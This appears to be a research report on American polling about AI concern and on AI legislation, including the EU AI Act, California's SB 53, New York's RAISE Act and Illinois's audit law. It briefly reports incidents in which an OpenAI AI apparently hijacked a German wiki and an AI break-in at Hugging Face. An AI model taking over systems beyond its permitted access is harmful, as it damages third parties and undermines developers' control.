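The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the results of all six surveys:

| Survey | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
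|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The December 2022 survey came about two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, and concern had barely changed. Concern then rose 14 points in under eight months. The more capable GPT-4, the open letter asking for a pause and the one-sentence statement on extinction all came out in those months, so the polls can't show which of them mattered most.

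Since then, concern has stayed between 50% and 52% over three years while AI systems became far more capable. A single jump from 37.5% to 51% matches every survey to within about a point, a much better fit than a steady climb.

The series has one break: the 2021 figures aren't strictly comparable with later ones. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, notes that in 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition. The difference in wording could have hidden a small change between the first two surveys, but it can't explain the jump in 2023.

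The flat total since 2023 also hides a good deal of movement between age groups:

| Age | More concerned, 2022 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 29% | 42% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 43% | 59% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 45% | 61% | 59% |

Since 2023, concern has risen 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Figures for a single age group are less precise than national ones, and some people have aged into the next group. But concern among those aged 50 to 64 fell from each survey to the next (59%, 56%, 52%, 47%), so that decline is probably real.

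This fits the Bass model with dropouts. Pew could test that explanation by checking how many individual respondents changed their answers, since it surveys a standing panel.

Worry about jobs may account for much of the rise in concern among the young. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Pew's main question doesn't ask people why they are concerned, so it measures general unease about AI and can't show when AI safety concern becomes mainstream.

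Wording also affects these results, and it affects the positive answers more than the negative ones. In March 2026 Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, without offering a middle answer. By Roser's figures, 55% chose harm and 34% chose good. Pew's survey that June did offer a middle answer, and 37% chose it. A similar share to Quinnipiac's, 52%, were more concerned than excited, but only 9% were more excited than concerned.

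### What a logistic curve would make of this

Suppose a forecaster had only Pew's first and last figures, 37% in November 2021 and 52% in June 2026. If everyone could eventually become concerned, the ratio of concerned people to those still to be persuaded was 37/63 in the first survey and 52/48 in the last, 4.64 years later. The logistic growth rate is then:

r = [ln(52/48) − ln(37/63)] / 4.64 ≈ 0.13 per year

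Concern takes 4.4/r, or about 33 years, to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. If concern can never exceed 60% of the public, the two ratios become 37/23 and 52/8. Then r is about 0.30, and the same rise takes 15 years.

| Assumed ceiling | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling | Implied figure for August 2023 | Forecast for June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33 | 43% | 65% |
| 60% | 15 | 44% | 57% |
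| 55% | 10 | 45% | 54% |

All three curves pass exactly through both points because each has two adjustable numbers. The two polls therefore provide no evidence about which ceiling is right, although the forecasts for 2030 differ by 11 percentage points. The curves also underestimate concern in August 2023, giving 43–45% when Pew found 52%, a difference far outside the margin of error.

Choosing other surveys from the same series gives very different answers. The figures for December 2022 and August 2023 imply that concern would take less than five years to rise from 10% to 90%. But concern was at 52% in both August 2023 and June 2026, which implies that it has stopped growing.

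Treating the spread of concern as imitation is the more basic mistake, because a burst of outside influence in 2023 fits the pattern better. If people mostly caught concern from each other, it should have grown quickly once half the country was concerned, unless almost everyone who would ever become concerned already was. Instead, growth stopped, perhaps because about as many people were losing concern as gaining it. Forecasters who accept this explanation should spend less time fitting curves and more time asking what could cause the next jump.

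### How many people worry about extinction?

Pollsters have asked about extinction less often, and have seldom repeated the same wording. The best comparison comes from Monmouth University, which asked Americans by telephone how worried they were that machines with artificial intelligence could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The share who were very or somewhat worried rose from 44% in 2015 to 55% in early 2023.

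Monmouth used the same question and the same kind of random sample both times, so the two polls are comparable, and a rise of 11 points is too large to be chance. The second poll took place only weeks after Pew's December 2022 survey, when general concern had hardly risen. Some of the growth in extinction worry therefore probably came before the big jump in general concern. With only two polls, eight years apart, nobody can say when the figure passed 50%. Monmouth closed its polling institute in 2025, so another pollster would have to adopt the question to continue the series.

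The other polls are hard to compare with Monmouth's or with one another:

| Poll | What it asked about | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth, 2015 | AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | Random, telephone | 44% worried |
| Zhang and Dafoe, 2018 | Likely result of machines that outperform people at most jobs | Online panel | 12% chose "extremely bad", possibly extinction |
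| Monmouth, early 2023 | Same as in 2015 | Random, telephone | 55% worried |
| YouGov, April 2023 | AI will cause the end of the human race | Online volunteers | 46% concerned |
| YouGov, mid-2025 | Same as in 2023 | Online volunteers | 43% concerned |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Random, telephone | 73% concerned |

Most of the difference between 12% in 2018 and 73% in 2026 comes from the questions, so the figures don't show a sixfold increase in concern. People are generally more likely to agree when a question requires them to believe less. Quinnipiac asked only whether people were concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten survival, and someone who thinks the chance is 2% could reasonably say yes. YouGov asked about AI actually causing the end of the human race. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Center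 for the Governance of AI, asked people which outcome they expected.

The fair comparisons are between polls by the same pollster. Monmouth's polls show a clear rise between 2015 and 2023. YouGov's show no rise after that, with figures ranging from the high thirties to the mid-forties. Monmouth's 55% and Quinnipiac's 73% both come from telephone polls of random samples, with different question wording. Wording alone probably doesn't explain the 18-point gap, but we can only guess how much of it is real growth.

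How pollsters find respondents also matters. Roser excludes polls of online volunteers from his comparison because some people who sign up for surveys answer carelessly or dishonestly. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but only 3% did when Pew asked its randomly recruited panel. Errors like that usually inflate the share who give an extreme answer. YouGov's extinction figures are lower than those from the telephone polls, so careless volunteers don't explain the gap. People may also be readier to express concern to a live interviewer than in an online form.

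The 2018 survey is more useful for showing how people ranked AI against other dangers at the time. Zhang and Dafoe gave each respondent five dangers from a list of 15 and asked how likely each was within ten years and how bad it would be. AI ranked near the bottom on both counts, according to *Appendix B* of their report. 28% thought widespread harm from AI was more than 60% likely, the second-lowest figure after synthetic biology, compared with 62% for large cyberattacks. 35% thought the harm from AI would be severe or catastrophic, the lowest of all 15, compared with 69% for weapons of mass destruction.

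Four years after Bostrom's book, the public saw AI as one of the lesser dangers on a long list, but 84% of respondents in the same survey agreed that AI needs careful management. In September 2026, Quinnipiac found that 91% thought it important for the United States to set up guardrails for AI. Questions like these are nearly useless for measuring a trend, because so many people agreed at the start that the percentage had little room to rise.

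### Did the warnings of September 2026 change minds?

Jacob Coxon's resignation post, the most widely seen warning about AI so far, apparently made no difference to general concern. Quinnipiac asked the same question before and after the post, which is rare for a major news event. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good was 55% in March and 53% in a poll of 1,202 adults on September 24–27, soon after the post.

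It may still have raised worry about extinction. No earlier poll seems to have asked the survival question in the same words, so the 73% could be a temporary peak, a lasting rise or the same share Quinnipiac would have found in March. Asking again in early 2027 would help to show which.

In the same poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in AI company leaders, which is a reason to doubt that those leaders' calls for a slowdown will do much to spread AI safety concern. Voters may hear the calls as advertising or as an admission of guilt. Politicians and independent scientists would probably be more persuasive.

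Large majorities want what the company leaders are asking for. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what AI companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Some of these people may want a slowdown because they worry about their jobs or electricity bills, so the poll is better evidence of a potential audience for AI safety policies than of agreement with the argument behind them.

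### Do extinction stories crowd out present harms?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms, as some critics claim. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they found that it does not (*Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, 2025).

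In one experiment, some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, some read about its present harms, and some read about its benefits. Everyone then rated how worried they were about a range of dangers. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Whichever headlines they had read, people were more worried about present harms than about extinction.

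This is good evidence against the simplest version of the criticism, in which a person has a fixed amount of worry and uses it up. But one danger could still crowd out another in the news or in legislation. Participants could rate every danger as serious, while a newspaper has one front page and a legislature has time for a few bills. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines within minutes, not the effect of years of coverage.

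If stories about extinction don't make people worry less about present harms, worrying about present harms may not make them worry less about extinction either. The fear that the public would lose interest in extinction if the movement were broad then looks weaker. The experiments did not test whether the leaders of such a movement would stop talking about extinction.

### Almost nobody puts AI first

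In July 2026, Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults by telephone to name the most important problem facing the country. Less than 0.5% gave an answer in the category "advancement of computers/technology". The figure had been just as low in every month since January except April, when it was 1%. Gallup accepts more than one answer from each person, and the July answers add up to 133%, so few people named AI even as an additional problem.

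Only 1% named the environment in the same poll, although most Americans say they worry about climate change. A low share on the open question could mean that people don't care about an issue, or that they care but think other problems are more pressing, such as a government they dislike (28% in July) or immigration (12%).

Some worry about AI also falls under other categories. Someone who expects a chatbot to take their job may answer "unemployment", and someone with a higher electricity bill may say "cost of living". The low score therefore understates general unease about AI. It probably doesn't understate AI safety concern by much, because few other categories fit someone whose greatest fear is losing control of AI.

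The percentages are so small that short-term changes mean little. With 1,200 respondents, a result of 0.5% has a margin of error of about half a point, so a rise to 1% could easily be chance. Gallup's question is poor at detecting the start of a trend, but it would readily detect a change like the one in public concern about pollution around 1970.

People choose AI slightly more often when a poll gives them a list of issues that includes it. In a July 2026 poll for the news outlet Puck (2026), voters chose the country's biggest issue from 16 options. AI was the first choice of 2% and the first or second choice of 4%, against 45% for the cost of living and 6% for the environment. In Puck's April poll, AI's shares were 1% and 3%. The eight options in Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2026), from a February survey about the midterm elections, included climate change and energy policy but not AI.

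Senior congressional staff didn't expect AI to matter much to voters either. In spring 2026, Punchbowl News asked them which three issues would be most important in the midterms (*The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 2026). Only 6% included AI and data centers, while 93% included inflation and the cost of living.

Far more people call AI important when they can choose as many issues as they like. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 35% of adults in an October AP-NORC poll counted AI among the most important issues for their vote. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports that about four in ten registered voters in the same poll wanted new laws regulating AI to be a high priority for the next Congress. About as many wanted Congress to investigate the Trump administration, and fewer wanted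 it to end military aid to Israel.

| Question (2026) | AI | Leading answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, July: most important problem, no list | Under 0.5% (technology) | 28% (government) |
| Puck, July: biggest issue, from a list | 2% | 29% (cost of living) |
| Puck, July: biggest or second biggest | 4% | 45% (cost of living) |
| EconoTimes, on AP-NORC, October: among the most important for your vote | 35% | 85% (economy) |
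| Sanders and Catalini, on AP-NORC, October: high priority for Congress | About 40% (new AI laws) | About 80% (cost of living) |

In response to different survey questions, almost nobody names AI as their main issue, but more than a third of the country calls it important. A politician can gain something by having a position on AI, but is unlikely to win or lose many votes on it alone.

The higher figures also cover more than safety. In Gallup's October poll of registered voters, 30% called data center construction extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, healthcare and the Iran war as the leading issues. Data centers raise questions about electricity, water and land, and 72% of Americans told Quinnipiac they would oppose one in their own community. PBS News'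 *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that concern about AI's environmental impact rose over the past year. An AI issue may well become salient before 2028, and it could easily be data centers.

### Other countries worry less

Americans are unusually worried about AI. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) write in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew has asked its question. In 2025, the share of people more concerned than excited was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50%, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%. Ipsos surveyed 32 countries for *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* and found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous.

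Some of this gap is older than ChatGPT. In 2019 Gallup asked people in 142 countries, on behalf of the Lloyd's Register Foundation, whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm their country over the next 20 years. In North America 47% said it would mostly harm, against 11% in East Asia. The North American figure is another reason to be careful when comparing answers to differently worded questions, because it is higher than the 37% Pew found two years later.

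These surveys measure general attitudes, and people who are excited about AI at work could still fear losing control of it. Still, the surveys are a reason not to use American polls to forecast opinion worldwide. An international agreement would need China and probably several other Asian countries. Low public worry there would not necessarily prevent one, since the Soviet government signed the 1963 test ban without having to answer to voters. But it does mean public pressure may be weak in some of the countries whose consent matters most.

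### Scoring the predictions

The polls can test several of the predictions drawn from the three histories:

| Prediction | Evidence so far | Score |
|---|---|---|
| General concern grows along an S-shaped curve | Flat, then a 14-point jump in 2023, then flat | Wrong |
| A majority worries about extinction or loss of control between 2014 and 2057 | Monmouth found 55% in early 2023, but YouGov has stayed below 50% | Probably right, though hard to miss |
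| Majority concern comes years before many people name AI unprompted | At least three and a half years so far | Right |
| AI becomes salient between 2022 and 2028 | 1% in Gallup's open question in September 2026 | Undecided |
| At pollution's speed, the share naming AI or technology reaches about 9% by January 2028 | No sustained rise yet | Undecided |

The date for majority concern depends on the poll question. In the earlier cases, pollsters' questions varied, and most required only mild concern, such as calling water pollution "somewhat serious" or fallout a "real danger". Monmouth's question about AI is about equally demanding, so it is the fairest match. By that measure, AI took nine years or less from 2014 to reach majority concern, which is slower than pollution (six years) but faster than fallout if the count starts in 1945 (12 years). AI hasn't reached majority concern on YouGov's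 stricter question.

The historical approach correctly predicted that worry would come before salience, but this was easy to predict, because worry takes little effort to express and nearly always comes first. The length of the gap between them is more informative. Pollution took about two years to go from majority concern in 1968 to a leading national issue in 1970. AI has already taken longer, and by this measure it now resembles climate change more than pollution. The Metaculus users who forecast 11.7% for January 2028 are in effect predicting that this resemblance will end within a year.

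The forecasts could still be right, because pollution was also at 1% shortly before it surged. But by then the share of people who called pollution serious had roughly doubled in three years, while Pew's measure of concern about AI has not risen since August 2023.

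## Do laws and bills show AI risk entering policy?

By one count, American states passed 144 laws about AI in 2025, and two of them dealt with catastrophe. Most of the rest concerned fake images, chatbots or officials' use of AI, so the surge in AI laws is mostly evidence of general unease. But the European Union's AI Act met the fourth milestone, the first binding law, in 2024. The United States still has no federal law of this kind, and there is no binding international treaty on the subject.

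### How many AI laws are there?

The 2025 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics, counted one state AI law in 2016, 49 in 2023 and 131 in 2024. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) puts the figure for 2025 at 150. For the same year, MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation for corporate clients, reported 144 in its *2025 State of State AI Policy*. New York University's Center on Technology Policy counted 159, according to its director in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026).

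| Tracker | What it counts | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to July 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | Laws whose final text includes the phrase "artificial intelligence" | 131 | 150 | – |
| MultiState | AI defined broadly, including facial recognition and driverless cars | 99 | 144 | – |
| Brennen | AI laws, with data center laws counted separately | – | 159 (121 by July 1) | 109 |

Much of the disagreement between trackers comes from their counting rules. MultiState would count a facial recognition law that never uses the words "artificial intelligence", but Stanford would not. Stanford would probably count a long education bill that mentions AI once. Trackers also assign laws to years differently. MultiState's list for 2025 includes two Virginia laws that the governor signed in 2024, because they belonged to a legislative session that ended in 2025.

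These differences matter most for measuring growth. From 2024 to 2025, the number of state AI laws rose 15% on Stanford's figures and 45% on MultiState's. Combining MultiState's 2024 count with Stanford's 2025 count would give 52%. Using one tracker for both years avoids this error, but the growth rate is still uncertain. Both trackers show an increase in 2025, though Stanford's count grew far more slowly than in 2024, when it more than doubled.

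Worldwide figures are a worse measure of whether AI risk is entering policy. The 2025 AI Index counted 1,889 mentions of AI in the legislatures of 75 countries in 2024, up from 1,557 a year earlier, but a mention could be a warning about extinction or praise for a new research center. The global figures in the 2026 edition cover only laws passed in G20 countries and use a new method, so they don't continue the earlier series. G20 countries passed 96 national AI laws from 2016 through 2025, including 25 in the United States and 17 in South Korea. Eleven of the 96 were passed in 2025.

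The G20 ranking also shows that a count of laws reveals little about their strength. China has only one law in the ranking, although its regulators issued mandatory rules on labeling AI-generated content in 2025. The European Union has no entry, so the ranking omits the AI Act, probably the most important AI law anywhere. A count of American federal regulations rose from one in 2016 to 58 in 2025, but the 58 include two orders from President Trump aimed at reducing regulation, one to remove barriers to AI development and the other to challenge state AI laws in court.

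Attention in Congress is easier to interpret. Eighteen witnesses appeared at hearings about AI in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Public concern in Pew's surveys followed much the same pattern, with one jump in 2023 and no growth since. The number of state AI laws kept rising for at least two more years, as one would expect if lawmakers needed time to turn their new interest into statutes.

### Why a smaller share of bills pass

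According to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, state lawmakers introduced fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023, 634 in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025. The number of bills nearly doubled from 2024 to 2025, but the number that became law rose by less than half, so the share that passed fell from about 16% to 12%.

The share of AI bills that become law has fallen, probably because legislators are introducing more similar bills rather than because resistance is growing. Introducing a bill takes little effort, and a popular subject attracts many near-copies that compete for the same few hours of debate. Fewer than 15% of state bills on all subjects become law, and the rate for AI bills has gone from slightly above normal to slightly below it.

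Some of the decline may also come from the way the bills are counted. New York lawmakers often introduce two versions of a bill to pass one law, and MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) counts both versions as bills but only one as a law. In 23 states, bills that did not pass in 2025 could carry over into 2026. Any that pass then will count as 2026 laws and will not raise the 2025 rate.

Counts of AI bills and laws are not much use for tracking concern about AI safety until someone sorts the laws by subject. The number of bills is a reasonable measure of how many legislators want to be seen acting on AI, though the number of laws is a better measure of what they can agree on.

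### What the laws are about

MultiState has done this for 2025. Its categories don't overlap, so they add up to the full 144:

| What the law does | Laws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts deepfakes, meaning realistic fake images, audio or video | 67 | 47% |
| Puts other duties on companies, such as chatbot makers and health insurers | 26 | 18% |
| Imposes no duties, for example by setting up a study group | 27 | 19% |
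| Regulates only government use of AI | 22 | 15% |
| Makes developers address catastrophic risk | 2 | 1% |

The two laws in the last row are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Someone reading all 144 closely would find traces of the AI risk framing in others. For example, Montana's Right to Compute Act mostly protects people's freedom to use AI, but it also requires companies that let AI run critical infrastructure to plan for a human to override it. Counting such laws would still leave the share at a few percent.

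The first half of 2026 was similar. States passed 14 of more than 100 bills on companion chatbots, which people talk to for friendship or emotional support. None of the 109 AI laws that Brennen counted by July 1 was a full catastrophic risk law, but the governor of Illinois signed one a few days later. Connecticut passed a narrower legal protection, for whistleblowers at companies developing the most advanced models.

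The total number of AI laws is therefore a poor guide to when concern about AI safety spread, just as the number of sanitary laws is a poor guide to when germ theory spread. But 1% of the laws could still have more than 1% of the effect. The 67 deepfake laws mostly repeat one another from state to state, while one well-enforced law on the leading developers could cover nearly every advanced model in the country.

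### The EU's rules on systemic risk

The EU added rules on catastrophic risk to the AI Act late in the legislative process. The European Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI according to its use, such as hiring or policing, and had no section on general-purpose models. Lawmakers added one after ChatGPT came out. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried and failed to replace the new duties with voluntary codes. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows fairly well, because the problem changed suddenly while lawmakers were already working on a bill that could address it. Without that bill, Europe's first rules on catastrophic risk would probably have come years later.

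The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must test such a model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyberattacks among the risks that developers must address. The AI risk framing, including both misuse and loss of control, is therefore part of an enforceable law.

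News reports of the Act's "delay" can mislead, because the rules on systemic risk kept to their timetable:

| Rule | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on developers of models with systemic risk | August 2025 | August 2025 |
| Commission can investigate and fine those developers | August 2026 | August 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
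| Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The later dates come from an amending law called the AI Omnibus, which the EU rushed through to take effect before the old August 2026 deadline (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and criticizes the EU for merely delaying them instead of fixing them.

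The EU's Omnibus postponed protections against present harms, such as unfair hiring software, but kept the rules on catastrophe. In the United States, Colorado lawmakers delayed and then heavily cut back a law against discrimination by AI systems. Critics of the extinction framing could cite these changes as evidence that concern about extinction crowds out concern about discrimination, but pressure from businesses is a simpler explanation. Rules on hiring software affect many ordinary businesses, which complain, while the rules on systemic risk affect a handful of developers. Protections against other present harms also advanced at the same time. For example, the Omnibus bans apps that make fake nude images, starting in December 2026.

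The European Commission can demand documents from an AI developer, then test a model itself, and finally order the company to fix, restrict or withdraw the model, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office has already sent requests for information to more than 30 developers, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*.

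How much this matters will depend on how the Commission uses its powers. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office has 145 staff, 38 of them on its safety team. Most of the leading American developers have signed a voluntary code on how to comply, but Meta has not. The Act also relies heavily on companies to report their own accidents. OpenAI filed a report with the Commission in September 2026 about a German wiki that its AI had hijacked, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that outside researchers had discovered the incident.

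### California's second attempt

California nearly enacted a much stricter law in 2024, when its legislature approved SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a way to shut a model down completely and an outside audit every year. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or a cyberattack doing at least $500 million of damage. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, while OpenAI, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress opposed it.

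Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost, though smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He then asked a group of experts for advice. In a June 2025 report, they warned of "irreversible harms" and recommended more transparency and whistleblower protection.

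Wiener then introduced SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident might involve help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack by AI acting without real human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. Large developers must publish a plan for managing such risks, report serious incidents to the state and send it summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. The law omits the vetoed bill's shutdown requirement, audits and ban on releasing dangerous models.

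New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after lawmakers agreed to replace much of the text with language close to California's. The amended act gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident.

Illinois then adopted part of what California had dropped. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the law Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, is the first in any state to require an independent audit every year. The audits don't start until 2028.

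The state penalties are tiny for the companies they cover. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the limits in Illinois as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. Under the EU's law, a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue could face a fine of $1.5 billion. If the state laws work, it will probably be by exposing companies that break their own published promises.

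State lotteries are a poor guide to how frontier AI safety laws will spread, because other states have little to gain by copying the three that exist. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that these laws are already a national standard in practice, since developers offer the same models everywhere. Counted by state, adoption looks very slow. One of the 48 states without such a law adopted one in 2026, or about 2%, close to the 3% average that Berry and Berry found for lotteries. At 2% a year, a typical state would take about 33 years to reach an even chance of having one.

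### The drive to override state laws

In 2025, Republicans in Congress attached a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to a large spending bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it that July. In December, President Trump issued an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold federal money from states with laws the government considers too burdensome. It exempted a few subjects, including child safety and data centers.

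Brennen looked for signs that this pressure had worked. By July 1, 2026, 29 states had passed a total of 109 AI laws, compared with 39 states and 121 laws by the same date in 2025. He concludes that the federal effort may have reduced the number of states passing AI laws without greatly reducing the number of laws.

The legislative calendar could explain much of this. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so they had none in 2026 and could account for four of the ten missing states. Texas passed 12 AI laws in 2025 by Stanford's count, which equals the difference between 121 and 109, although the two trackers use different rules. Comparing 2026 with 2024, another even-numbered year, would be fairer.

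If the threats had deterred states, we would also expect those with the most to lose to have held back, but they didn't clearly do so. The order threatened federal broadband grants. States that had passed AI laws by July were due an average of $742 million in these grants, compared with $921 million for those that hadn't. But California is so large that if it passes the laws it is expected to, the averages will become $874 million and $780 million. Republican-run states were only slightly less likely to have acted than Democratic ones, at 61% compared with 69%.

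The pressure may have had more influence on what states chose to regulate. Two states passed companion chatbot laws in 2025 and 14 did in 2026, including eight under full Republican control. The order exempted child safety, which made chatbots a safe subject to regulate. But lawsuits over teenagers' suicides had also made chatbot laws more urgent, and the data can't separate the effect of the exemption from that of the lawsuits. Laws on catastrophic risk have no exemption, and so far only states run by Democrats have passed them.

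Members of Congress have begun to propose federal rules on the same danger. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. In return, it would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers.

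In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the sponsors. It includes independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes him as saying it will "protect Americans from catastrophic risk". A few years earlier, it would have been unusual for a Republican sponsor to say that about AI. The drive to override state AI laws has helped bring the AI risk framing into Congress, because members who want one national rule have to offer something in place of those laws.

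Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that 11 AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap Up* (2026) considers a federal override of state laws unlikely in the near term. According to Brennen, the administration has restricted or delayed some advanced models on national security grounds without waiting for Congress, so counting statutes misses these decisions.

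### Did the first law come when the forecast expected?

The lags in the three histories, counted from Bostrom's book in 2014, gave a central date of 2030 for the first binding law and an 80% range of 2018 to 2080. Several rules could qualify:

| Rule | Year | Years from 2014 | Does it pass the milestone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| President Biden's executive order | 2023 | 9 | Doubtful: it made developers report safety tests, not reduce risks, and Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
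| EU AI Act becomes law | 2024 | 10 | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | 2025 | 11 | Yes, for a state |
| Commission can fine developers over systemic risk | 2026 | 12 | Only for someone who counts from enforcement |
| US federal statute | None yet | More than 12 | No |

The AI Act is the best evidence that AI risk has entered policy, because it places an enforceable duty on developers to guard against catastrophe. The central forecast was 2030, six years later than the actual date of 2024. That is a large error for anyone who planned around 2030, though 2024 is well inside the forecast range.

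The AI Act should count as AI risk entering policy in 2024, because New York's ban on spitting counted for germ theory and was much weaker. A stricter judge could argue that the AI Act is still too weak. The Clean Air Act of 1970 set national standards for air quality, but no AI law yet defines how much risk of catastrophe is too much, and developers largely write their own safety plans. By that standard, the AI Act is closer to the weaker pollution laws of the 1950s and 1960s, and the milestone would still be ahead.

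The median forecast for an American federal law is 2038. The FRONTIER Act already has sponsors from both parties, which is a reason to expect a law sooner.

Two of the narrower predictions have held up well. The first was that early laws would make companies test, plan and report before governments imposed hard limits, which is almost exactly what happened to SB 1047 and RAISE. The second was that new laws would reuse existing drafts. Wiener's second bill grew out of his first, and Illinois copied most of its law from California and New York.

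The prediction that laws would follow accidents has failed so far. The EU, California and New York all acted before AI had caused any disaster, and Pritzker signed the Illinois law before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. In Europe, the release of ChatGPT seems to have prompted legislation in the way an accident was expected to. These laws also passed while 1% or fewer of Americans named technology as the country's main problem, whereas pollution had become a leading public issue by the time Congress passed its strict pollution law. A fairly small number of experts and legislators acted on AI before it became a public priority, which suggests that low salience is a poor reason to rule out early laws.

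### No binding agreement between countries

Progress toward an international agreement has been slower, and by some measures has gone backward. The United States and Britain signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. Two summits later, in Paris in February 2025, 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Their refusal is weak evidence of indifference to catastrophic risk, because the Paris declaration was mostly about other things, and the British government complained that it didn't cover national security enough.

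Other steps in 2025 also imposed no obligations. G7 leaders promised to coordinate on AI safety in June, and China published a 13-point plan for global AI governance in July. In August the United Nations approved a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The panel may matter most, since the IPCC also began as a body that only summarized research, four years before the first climate treaty.

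There is one binding treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, opened it for signature in September 2024. It requires countries to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, but not to prevent catastrophe or loss of control. It therefore doesn't meet the fifth milestone, for the same reason that a ban on fake nude images doesn't meet the fourth.

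An international agreement on AI isn't late by historical standards. Based on past lags, it would come between 2024 and 2040, or in 2032 if the delay were as long as the one before the nuclear test ban. The test ban needed only three governments to agree at first. For AI, the consent of the United States and China matters most, but President Trump opposes a slowdown, and China's plan, like the declarations before it, would not be binding.

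## Do research papers and citations show experts taking up AI safety?

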